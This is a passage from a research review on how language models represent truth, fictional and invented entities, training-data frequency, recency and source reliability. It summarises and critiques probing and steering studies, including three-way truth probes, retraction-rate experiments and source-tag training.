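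For example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Ranking by probability put the correct answer first in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, but its highest score was only 0.465, so with the usual cutoff of 0.5 it would have rejected every answer.

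Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Likelihood is a poor explanation for these cases, even though the probe could have learned to favour likely answers from its training data, which paired the model's preferred answers, when correct, with wrong answers from more random sampling.

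Villuri and colleagues show that knowledge can also look hidden when it is already present in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed logically from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. This difference always favoured "yes" but tended to be larger for valid conclusions, so moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using activations. In the 8B model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the output's.

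A misplaced cutoff may explain the results of many older studies that compared the accuracy of probes and outputs. It can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank.

### Failing to start the answer

Models sometimes seem to miss a correct answer at its first word. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 500 PopQA questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and selected the cases where the model did not favour the correct first token. They then tried to read the correct token from the middle layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question, which would happen by chance about one time in nine.

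Depending on the model and the reading method, between 23% and 43% of these failures were readable, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. The three reading methods often disagreed about which answers were readable, and only 10% to 16% of failures were readable by all three. The effect is real, but it appears in only a minority of failures, and the result for any single answer is weak evidence.

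Asking the same question in different formats gives better evidence that a model has stored a fact. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one format led to the correct answer and another did not. They copied the last token's activation from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network. This produced the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while copying from a different question did so in at most 12%. The mismatches between formats show that a model can fail to give a fact it has stored just because of how the question is laid out. The transfer itself is not surprising, since the copied activation probably already favours the answer.

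Correcting the first token does not always correct the rest of the answer. When the researchers directly strengthened the correct first token, the models selected it in 83% to 92% of failures but completed the whole answer correctly in only 31% to 38%. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a separate paper whose title begins with the same words. They wrote the correct first token into the responses of 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token.

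The first token also gives a hint about the rest of the answer. Sok and colleagues checked for this by comparing correct beginnings with wrong ones of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. Models continued the correct ones with more confidence, which suggests that they were not relying on the hint alone. However, searching over possible beginnings without knowing the answer helped little, because the models still preferred their own wrong ones.

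The gap between storing and recalling facts also appears in larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They report that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that include the original Wikipedia context. It counts as known only if the model correctly answers all four questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would store 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though the recall questions were no harder than the storage tasks. The differences between rare and popular facts are more informative.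 Models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

### Which results conflict

Separating the kinds of error resolves some of the disagreement about truth signals. A probe that scores 0.89 on PopQA, as one did in Luo and colleagues' tests, may be detecting mostly unassociated errors. This score is compatible with the poor results on associated errors, since the weighted average calculated above is also 0.89.

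The studies also differ in which answers they compare. A detector of wrong answers has to compare answers to different questions, whose subjects vary greatly in familiarity. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so the subject's familiarity can't help a probe tell them apart. A probe could therefore be good at choosing between answers to one question but bad at detecting wrong answers across questions. For example, it could rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace and still give "Chicago" a higher score than a correct answer about an obscure person.

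The point at which activations are read may also matter. Cheang and colleagues found the overlap between associated errors and correct answers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated an answer. Gekhman and colleagues' probe reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer. The model can then evaluate whether the answer fits the question, which is a different task from recalling the answer.

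The evidence still conflicts on the broader claim that activations reflect recall and not truth. The Volvo B58 case looks very much like an associated error, because "B58" is also linked with BMW, yet Gemma's activations favoured the correct answer, Volvo. If many associated errors are like this one, the claim is too strong. Neither study shows how common such cases are, because Gekhman and colleagues did not sort errors by association, and Cheang and colleagues did not compare alternative answers to the same question. The obvious experiment is to pair errors like "Chicago" with the correct answers and see which a probe ranks higher.

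## Fictional and invented things

The sentence "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is correct within *The Lord of the Rings* but isn't true of the world. Its names are familiar, many texts repeat it, and no source contradicts it, whereas sources do contradict the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. It is about as familiar, fluent and consistent with the training text as a documented fact, so a model that internally distinguishes the two must be using something other than these properties.

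The probability a model assigns to a place name is only a rough guide to whether the sentence is about a real city. Dies and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 models they studied assigned higher probabilities, on average, to place names in true sentences about cities than to those in sentences about fictional cities. The difference was sometimes very small, as in the chat version of Gemma-3-27B (0.195 against 0.192). The chat version of Gemma-7B assigned a lower average probability to the names in the true sentences (0.141) than to those in the fictional ones (0.159).

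### Truth within a story

Probes trained on real-world facts also rank true claims about fictional worlds above false ones, as Ying and colleagues found in the transfer study described earlier. Their fictional claims usually contained no sign that they came from a story. For example, one claim gives Captain America's real name as Steve Rogers, and the false version gives it as Tony Stark, another character.

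The true and false claims about Captain America are about the same fictional person, so anything that fiction adds to the activations is probably present in both. Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the claim is true in the world it describes and −1 if it isn't, and the second is 1 for fiction and 0 for reality. A probe trained on real facts takes the difference between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which gives the direction (2, 0). It then gives the true claim about Captain America, (1, 1), a score of 2 and the false one, (−1, 1), a score of −2. The probe ranks the claims correctly without using the number that marks them as fiction, and it would rank them just as well if the model had no such number.

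The ranking would also stay the same if fiction lowered every score by the same amount. When Sturgeon and colleagues put plain statements into a chat format, the general level of their truth probe's scores shifted in a similar way, but in Llama-3.3-70B the probe still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92. To find out whether a probe scores fiction differently, we would have to compare its scores for true claims about Captain America with those for true claims about real people.

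Ying and colleagues also found directions that work only on the fictional claims. These directions separate true from false within stories, so they aren't markers of fiction either. A truth probe could therefore help check a summary of a novel, but it might label the same sentences as true in a history essay.

### Why two labels are not enough

A probe with only the labels "true" and "false" has to apply one of them to a claim about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes a third label, "neither". A claim counts as true if what the model has learned supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise. If both thresholds are 0.9, a claim with a probability of 0.95 is true, one with 0.03 is false, and one with 0.5 is neither. A claim about a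 real village that never appeared in the training data is also "neither" by this definition, because the model has no knowledge of the village.

A simple repair would be to let a two-way probe abstain when it is unsure. The researchers did this with conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled statements to decide how poor a fit is too poor. For each possible label of a new statement, it computes

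p = (1 + number of labelled statements that fit their own label at least as badly) / (1 + number of labelled statements)

and drops the label if p is 0.1 or less. Suppose there are 99 labelled statements, and only four of them fit their labels as badly as the new statement fits "true". Then p is 5/100, or 0.05, and "true" is out. If exactly one label remains, the probe gives that label, and otherwise it abstains. The remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new statements resemble the labelled ones.

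For a two-way probe, this turns a band of scores around the cutoff into "neither". That helps only if statements about invented things fall in the band, and most don't. In Llama-3-8B, a mass-mean probe separated true from false statements about real cities well, but it confidently classified most statements about invented cities as true or false. The 90% guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the labelled statements were all about real cities. The model may still distinguish an invented city such as Norminsk from known places, since the probe reads a single direction and the difference may lie along another.

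### A probe with three classes

The researchers' probe instead learns all three classes and reads every token of a statement. Most earlier probes read only the last token, which works only if information about truth reaches that token. But reading every token complicates training, because the label "true" applies to the whole sentence. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the words "The city of" can't be true or false.

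Multiple-instance learning is a way to train a classifier when only groups of examples have labels. Here each statement is a group and its tokens are the examples. To build the part of the probe that recognises true statements, the researchers first fitted a linear classifier under two rules. Every token in a false or invented statement had to count as negative, but a true statement needed only one positive token. If one token out of n scores +1 and the others −1, their average is

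(2 − n)/n,

which is −0.8 for ten tokens, so the classifier asks only that the average for a true statement reach about this level.

The researchers then used this classifier to score every token in the true statements. They kept the highest-scoring tokens as positive examples if they came from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia", and relabelled the rest as negative. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens. They repeated the procedure for false and for invented statements, and combined the three results into probabilities that add up to 1. The method needs some help finding the informative tokens, since the researchers specified which part of each training sentence completes the claim.

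The researchers tested the probe on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, uses of medicines, and definitions of words. For the invented statements, a program learned which letters tend to follow each other in real names and generated new names from these patterns. The researchers then removed any names that existed. Of 500 generated city names, 219 remained after a database check and a web search.

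They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every label is correct and 0 when the labels are no better than guesses. On all test statements, including those on which it would have abstained, the three-way probe averaged 0.96 for cities, 0.79 for medicines and 0.87 for words. The mass-mean probe with abstention scored between 0.60 and 0.80 for cities and between 0.48 and 0.60 for medicines, depending on the model. Asking the models directly gave scores from 0 to 0.82 for cities and at most 0.35 for words. Prompted models often favoured one answer, such as "false", and small changes in the wording of the instructions could change the results considerably. Like the model that answered "yes" to every logic question, these models may have contained more information than their answers showed.

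Much of the improvement over two-way probes seems to come from adding the third class. An ordinary three-class classifier that read only the last token did about as well on that token. Reading every token helped more when the probe had to judge a whole sentence without knowing which token to use. It also improved transfer to new topics, but transfer was still uneven. A probe trained on word definitions scored 0.90 on cities, while one trained on cities scored only 0.63 on word definitions.

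The researchers describe the third class as a signal distinct from truth and falsehood. But every "neither" statement in their data contained invented names, and every true or false statement was about real things. A detector of unfamiliar names, like the ones described earlier, would do well on this class without representing anything about truth. The researchers acknowledge that using invented names as a stand-in for missing knowledge needs further validation. A harder test would include unfamiliar real names, or familiar names that don't belong to real things.

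The steering results are inconclusive. The researchers added each probe's "true" direction just before the end of a statement and measured how much more this affected the correct ending than it affected random words. Relative to the variation that the direction left unexplained, the effect was 0.44 for the three-way probe, 0.41 for the method from *Truth is Universal*, which uses separate truth and polarity directions, and 0.16 for the mass-mean probe. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap almost completely. The measure also ignores the sign of the effect, so pushing a model away from the correct answer would count too. The researchers didn't steer with the "neither" direction, so these tests can't show whether models use it.

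### Treating fiction as true

Dies and colleagues, two of whom developed the three-way probe, added the familiar names that the earlier data lacked. They collected fictional cities such as Quahog, the Rhode Island town in the cartoon *Family Guy*, and fictional medicines and diseases. Their fictional words came from Roald Dahl's books and from Dothraki and Na'vi, languages made up for *Game of Thrones* and *Avatar*. They labelled all statements about these names and words "neither", including the ones that are correct in their stories.

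They wanted to know how much a model's judgments of real truths change when someone treats statements of this kind as true. To test this on activations, they first trained a probe like the one just described to separate real truths from everything else, including false, fictional and invented statements. They then moved one of the "neither" groups to the true side, retrained the probe, and tested it on real truths that it had not seen in training. The main measure is

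retraction rate = real truths accepted before but rejected after / real truths accepted before.

If the original probe accepted 500 real truths and the retrained one rejected 10 of those, the rate would be 2%.

They also ran a version with prompts, in which they put 100 statements from one of the groups before each test statement and asked the model whether the test statement was true, false or neither. They counted a truth as retracted if the model called it true without the extra statements but not with them.

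In the table, the prompting figures are medians across the 21 models, while the probe figures combine all the models' judgments, using the counts that Dies and colleagues report. The "invented" statements come in two versions, one with names spelled like real names and one with names spelled like fictional names.

| Group treated as true | Prompting, cities | Prompting, words | Probe, cities | Probe, medicines | Probe, words |
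|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 51% | 49% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional and correct in the story | 17% | 29% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

When added to prompts, invented statements disrupted the models' truth judgments much more than fictional ones did, and in several cases the models stopped accepting more than half of the truths they had accepted before. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material makes truth judgments less stable. The pattern held with 20 or 50 added statements instead of 100, and when the baseline prompt contained real truths instead of no extra statements. Extra text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

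It is less clear that the models stopped treating the truths as true. The study counts a switch from "true" to "neither" the same as a switch to "false". After a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk, a model may simply predict that "neither" is the right kind of answer. Some of the true statements that switched were also debatable. Recurring types included rare words, ambiguous place names and loose categories, as in "A violin is a string", where a switch is understandable.

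### The matched-wording controls

Fictional names often look unusual, so a model might react to their spelling rather than to whether they appeared in its training data. Dies and colleagues therefore made the second set of invented names, which has roughly the same distribution of letter pairs as the fictional names. One sentence in this set places the city of Eustapor in Oklanian. If only spelling mattered, the set should have had about the same effect as the fictional names. But with prompts about cities, it led to a retraction rate of 53%, compared with 27% for fiction.

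The control is useful, but it matches only the letter pairs. Fictional statements also describe relationships that make sense in a story, and some mention real places, such as Rhode Island or the Pacific Ocean. The invented statements pair names at random. The greater disturbance may therefore come from unfamiliar names, meaningless relationships, or the lack of any reference to real things. Repeating the test with claims from a new, coherent story about invented cities could separate these explanations.

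### What relabelling measures

The probe and prompting tests measure different things, so the probe results are less reassuring than they look next to the prompting results. Extra statements in a prompt can change a model's activations, whereas relabelling changes only the probe. A low retraction rate after relabelling therefore means that the probe's boundary could move to include another group without excluding many truths, not that the model's existing beliefs stayed stable when a new one was introduced.

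Whether it can do so depends partly on the type of probe. Suppose that true statements have the activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and fictional ones (0, 4). If we put equal numbers of true and fictional statements on the true side, the average there becomes (0.5, 2). The mass-mean direction is then

(0.5, 2) − (−1, 0) = (1.5, 2),

and the midpoint is (−0.25, 1). A true statement is (1.25, −1) from the midpoint, so it scores 1.5 × 1.25 − 2 × 1 = −0.125, and the probe now rejects it. But the direction (2, 1) with a cutoff of zero would still work, giving true statements 2, fictional ones 4 and false ones −2. A classifier fitted to sort the data could find such a direction, while a mass-mean probe has to use the averages.

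Dies and colleagues tested this sensitivity by generating random vectors with roughly the same statistics as real activations and labelling them as true. With the three-way method, the retraction rates were 1.9% for cities, 3.1% for medicines and 4.8% for words. The rates for cities and words are close to those for fictional statements, but the rate for medicines is well above its rate for fictional statements and matches its rate for invented ones. With a mass-mean probe on the same models, the rates were 40% for cities and 54% for medicines. The researchers attribute these high rates to the probe rather than the models, and they are surely right. By the same reasoning, the three-way method's low rates can't be attributed to the models alone.

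The size of each group may matter too. The dataset contains 1,752 statements about invented cities spelled like real ones, but only 700 about fictional cities. Moving the larger group to the true side could make a probe more likely to label any statement true. After that move, the probe accepted 63% of the real truths it had previously missed, compared with 40% after the fictional group was moved. This could help explain why the probe lost so few truths when the invented cities were moved. A fairer comparison would use groups of equal size and also report how often each probe accepts false statements.

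The retraction rate also covers only true statements about the real world, so it doesn't measure how often the original probe rejected statements about Bikini Bottom. That number would be more useful for judging whether models mark claims as fictional.

### Features labelled as fiction

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for a marker of fiction, because they can find features that researchers didn't specify in advance. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, lists one from GPT-2 Small labelled "fictional elements or settings". It is one of 24,576 features in an autoencoder applied to the residual stream near the start of the network, and it is active on 0.016% of tokens.

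The label is a guess by the language model GPT-3.5, based on tokens and how strongly the feature responds to them. GPT-4o mini produced a similar label, "references to fictional concepts or entities". The feature's output partly fits these labels. It directly raises the scores of next tokens such as "fictional", "universes" and "fictitious", but also those of fragments such as "istically" and "ized", which have no obvious connection with fiction.

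These labels are a good reason to investigate the feature, but they don't establish that it marks claims about fictional things. It might respond mainly to phrases that openly refer to fiction, such as "in the Marvel universe". That would be useful for predicting text, but it wouldn't help the model recognize Bikini Bottom as fictional in a sentence without such a phrase. A label based on a feature's strongest responses can also miss what the feature does when it responds weakly, and it doesn't show how many fictional passages fail to activate it.

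A proper test would use matched sentences about real and fictional cities, without words like "fictional" or "cartoon", and measure how often the feature is active on each. It would also include invented cities, since a feature that responded equally to Quahog and Norminsk might be detecting only that neither is a known real place. Researchers could test whether the model uses the feature by suppressing it partway through a story and checking whether the continuation starts to treat the setting as real.

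### Questions about concepts that do not exist

Behavioural tests give some idea of how models treat invented things that nobody has labelled as invented. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in physics, law, history and other subjects. They told the models to present each concept as real and to mark one of four answers as correct. The models then answered their own and each other's questions.

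Because there were no facts to know, we might expect about 25% correct. Zhou and colleagues found that the models picked the intended answer 54% of the time, excluding cases where they refused to answer. In another version, the writing model first composed a textbook paragraph about its concept and then wrote a question based on that paragraph. The figure rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

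Part of this comes from test-taking clues. In the questions based on a paragraph, the intended answer was often the longest. But choosing the longest answer, or the one with the lowest perplexity, scored lower than the models did. The researchers also tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. The models evidently had some shared basis for picking the answer that sounded right, beyond these simple clues.

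Two models can agree on an answer that has no source, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a claim is documented. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse such questions more often. Chat training isn't the only cause of the effect, since it also appeared in the base version of Mistral 7B, though not in the older GPT-NeoX 20B.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell that the concepts were invented. They added a fifth option saying that the concept does not exist. Separately, they showed the models the textbook paragraphs and asked whether these described real concepts. On average, the models identified the paragraphs as fiction much more often than they chose the fifth option for the matching questions. The researchers conclude that models can detect fiction when asked directly but often fail to use that ability. This fits the finding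 that the Polish models separated real from invented athletes internally but still described the invented ones. However, a full paragraph contains more clues than a short question, so the questions may also have been harder to recognise as fiction.

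## What training leaves behind: frequency, recency and source

Documented facts and made-up claims usually reach a model in different ways. Suppose a news agency reports the cost of a new bridge in Surat and 100 newspapers reprint the story. If 100 reporters instead each checked the cost and wrote their own articles, the same number of documents would state the claim. But the separate articles would be much better evidence, because the reprints all rely on one source.

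We can therefore count three things. The co-occurrence count is how often the bridge and the price appear together in the training text, even where the text disputes the figure. The document count is how many documents state the claim. The source count is how many independent sources support the claim, and it is the closest of the three to attestation. Most research on training frequency uses co-occurrence, because a program can find two names in one text more easily than it can determine what the text says about them. "Obama" and "Chicago" have a high co-occurrence count, although few of those texts say that he was born there.

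Copying is common enough for the difference to matter. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and missed many matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

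Removing near-duplicates before training brings the number of documents closer to the number of sources. The detector that Metales and colleagues used found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded, so a reworded copy can still be counted as a new report.

### Frequency and linear maps

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether the frequency of facts in training affects how a model represents them. They approximated relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, with linear maps. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the map takes s, the activation at the end of the name in a middle layer, and estimates the last layer's activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet":

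final activation ≈ βWs + b.

W measures how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The constant b comes from the same examples, and β corrects for slopes that are otherwise too small. A good map also works for musicians who were not among the eight. The causality test uses the map to edit the activation for Miles Davis and tries to make the model name another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. The score is the share of edits that succeed.

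Across 25 relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count of each relation's subjects and objects. Causality averaged more than 0.9 once that count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

The thresholds also held for versions of OLMo saved during training. The most frequent relations already had good maps after 41 billion of about 2 trillion training tokens, so the maps depend on exposure to the facts and not only on how capable the model is. But a model can recall facts without a good map. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though the map's causality was only 44% and a star and its constellation appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

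Frequent relations may also have good maps for reasons other than frequency. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested 28 relations in the newer OLMo 3 7B. Map quality correlated at only 0.46 with co-occurrence and at 0.57 with the frequency of the answers alone. A better predictor, at 0.74, was how strongly the subject promotes the answer after a neutral prompt such as "Russia is known for". This is not a failed replication, because the study measured quality differently, by how often the map agrees with the model's own answer, and used rank correlations. Frequency is probably only one of several influences on map quality.

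Researchers can also use the link in reverse, to estimate how often a name appeared in unpublished training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo-7B to predict the frequency of objects, such as "The Beatles", from the scores of the maps. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for a regression that used the model's probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. A regression trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo did less well. It put 49% of its estimates within that range, compared with 41% for both alternatives.

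Estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were less useful. From GPT-J to OLMo, the regression was within a factor of ten for 68% of pairs, compared with 67% for guessing the average. Estimates for single names could also be far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry. The maps therefore contain some information about how common a name is, but they are a poor way to count how often a model has seen a particular claim. Their scores also come from experiments that researchers run on the model, and these results don't show that the model itself uses its training frequencies.

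### Frequency and recall

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked how well OLMo-7B recalled 1,197 facts in 12 languages over the course of its training. For each fact, they counted the training documents that contain both its subject and its object. After 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, this count was only weakly related to recall. By 30,000 steps, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of correct recall was 0.95, and at 400,000 steps it was 0.93.

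These correlations apparently describe groups of facts with similar counts, and counts predicted the recall of single facts less well. Liu and colleagues chose the best cutoff for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it and none below it. In English, the cutoff was 108 documents and the predictions were 82% accurate. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. In Arabic, the predictions were 83% accurate, and all the errors were facts that the model recalled despite a low count, as we would expect if the rule predicted failure nearly every time.

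Training text in another language explains some of the exceptions. For instance, the model could recall certain facts that were rare in Catalan, mainly because their English versions were common. This happened mostly with relations whose answers are names, which often look alike in both languages. Counting a fact's appearances in only one language can therefore understate its support in training.

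Why should frequency strengthen a stored fact at all? Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, proved a result for a model with a single attention layer. In that model, each subject, relation and answer is one token with a fixed vector φ. They define the strength, or salience, of a fact as

S = φ(answer)ᵀ V φ(subject),

where V is a matrix of learned weights. This is the score that the subject alone gives to the answer. If the model sees the subject with that relation n times in one pass through the data, then

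S ≥ n c ε,

where ε is the learning rate and c is a positive constant. The strength therefore grows at least in proportion to the count.

The theorem has a condition, because the answer's score falls a little whenever the subject appears with a different answer. The subject may appear at most

n e^(−A) (T − 1) / (2e^B)

times in total, where T is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and A and B limit the size of the attention weights and of V during training. With T = 10,001 and both limits at 1, the subject may appear about 677 times for every appearance of the fact. With both limits at 5, the figure is 0.23. A subject appears at least as often as any fact about it, so in that case the condition can't hold and the theorem gives no guarantee.

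The theorem also counts a reprint the same as a separate report, since each adds one to n. Ghosal and colleagues assumed that all the training statements were true, but the definition of S doesn't depend on that, so a false answer that appeared often in the training data would become strong in the same way.

A fact's strength affects whether the model can use it. In the one-layer model, the answer can go wrong if attention to the subject falls to d/S or below, where S is the fact's strength and d is a constant, so doubling the strength halves this threshold. Ghosal and colleagues therefore predicted that further training on obscure facts would teach a model to ignore the subject and guess a typical answer. They fine-tuned models on questions about either well-known or obscure subjects, with the same three answers (USA, soccer and actor) in both sets. On new questions with other answers, the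 models trained on well-known subjects were right 44.5% of the time, and those trained on obscure subjects 37.4%. In Llama-7B, training on well-known subjects also led to more attention to the subject, as the theory predicts.

### When the model learned it

A model's activations also contain some information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took questions about 16,000 famous people and replaced each person's name with a made-up alias, so that the names were new to Llama-3.2-1B. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time, with five passes through each group's questions. Then they asked a new type of question, such as what an alias means, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 13 of 16.

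They averaged the activations for each group and defined a direction as the difference between the first and last groups' averages. Along this direction, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. The first and last groups were at opposite ends partly because they were used to define the direction, but the other four could have fallen in any order. If that order were random, it would be right only one time in 24. It was right in all four runs, including two that were not used to calculate the direction. The lines were also roughly parallel, so the direction may have existed before the finetuning began.

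Averages can line up even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on some of the people from the first and last groups and tested the probes on others. The probes were over 90% accurate, where chance was 50%, though they did worse on groups that were closer together in training. When the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, the probes did no better than chance, so they had not been relying on the aliases alone.

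To test whether greater confidence about recent material explained the signal, the researchers trained a model on two groups and calculated 13 statistics for its activations and predictions. Six described the activation, such as its length, and seven described the model's scores for the next token, such as how evenly it spread its probability. They then selected training examples for a new probe so that each combination of the six activation statistics was equally common in both groups, and did the same separately for the seven prediction statistics. At eight of the last ten token positions, this matching reduced accuracy no more than randomly selecting the same number of examples. Matching confidence over longer continuations reduced accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, which still left most of the signal unexplained.

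These controls are evidence against a simple effect of confidence, but the direction may not simply track recency either. Training on one group 15 times instead of five moved its average further towards the recent end, and training on an old group again moved that group's average to the recent end. After another 30 rounds of training on all six groups together, the averages kept the same order, although the accuracy of the probes fell to about 63%. Exposure in those rounds was equally recent for every group, so recency alone can't explain the order. The direction might instead reflect how strongly the model has stored a name, with later training partly weakening what it stored from earlier groups. Frequency and recency would then be hard to distinguish using activations alone.

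The signal also mainly reflects names rather than claims about them. In another version, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions. Probes identified which stage had contained a question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. So the activations might show that Surat appeared recently in training without showing when the model learned the price of the bridge.

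The model can learn to use the information about names. After training on questions about which of two stages an alias came from, it answered 79.8% correctly for new aliases, but this doesn't show that it uses the information in ordinary answers. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, but all of these experiments added artificial stages to a finished model. Ordinary pretraining usually shuffles its data, so it may not leave such a clear order.

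### A source can change what the model learns

The experiment with a reliable and an unreliable source tag, mentioned near the beginning, comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Their main model was Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. They again gave famous people aliases, and they used random strings as tags. Each definition combined a tag, an alias and a name to mean something like "this source says that xyz is Cleopatra".

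In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, questions and answers about those aliases. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers matched it. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". If a definition with the unreliable tag identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else. The model could therefore predict answers better by using the reliable source's definitions and ignoring the other's.

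The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, under both tags. There were no questions, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the sources differently. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but when asked about the people behind the new aliases, it answered more in line with the definitions under the reliable tag than with those under the other tag.

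The effect was stronger when the tags predicted reliability better. When each tag was right half the time in the first stage, the model didn't distinguish between them later. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model followed it even for many of the aliases where the questions and answers contradicted it. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and also appeared in Llama-2-7B.

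The test questions did not include the tags, so the difference had to come from the model's weights. The model may store each definition with a label for its source and use that label when it answers. Alternatively, the tag may affect how the weights change during training on the definition, so that no label is needed afterward. To look for a label, the researchers trained probes to identify a definition's tag from the model's activations on questions about its alias. The probes failed, even though the tags had affected learning. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions. A readable label can therefore exist, but the effect doesn't seem to depend on one.

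The failed probes are weaker evidence than they look. They couldn't even detect whether an alias had been defined, although reliable definitions had improved the model's answers, so they probably missed information that the model had. The weight changes that training would produce give more direct support. Before the second stage, the researchers compared the change from learning a new definition with the change from learning the answers that follow from it. The two changes were closer in direction when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning it would also move the model further towards the right answers.

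It is less clear that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. When the researchers asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on definitions under a third tag, which it had never seen in the first stage, than on those under the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, but the model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable source. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions under the reliable tag than on those under the new one.

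If a source's reliability works by changing how firmly a model stores a claim, its effect may look the same after training as the effect of frequency. A model could store a claim firmly because it appeared a few times in a trusted source or many times in a doubtful one. Even a probe that measured this firmness perfectly would then not reveal which had produced it.

### Repetition and corroboration

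No published training experiment appears to vary the number of independent sources while keeping the number of repetitions fixed. But a model that only counted repetitions could still benefit from independent sources, because independent mistakes tend to differ. Suppose 70 of the 100 reporters get the price of the bridge right and the other 30 each print a different wrong figure. The correct price then appears 70 times and each wrong one once. If instead one agency gets the price wrong and 100 newspapers copy it, the wrong price appears 100 times.

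In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models prefer correct answers beyond what counting would produce. He trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and measured

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers].

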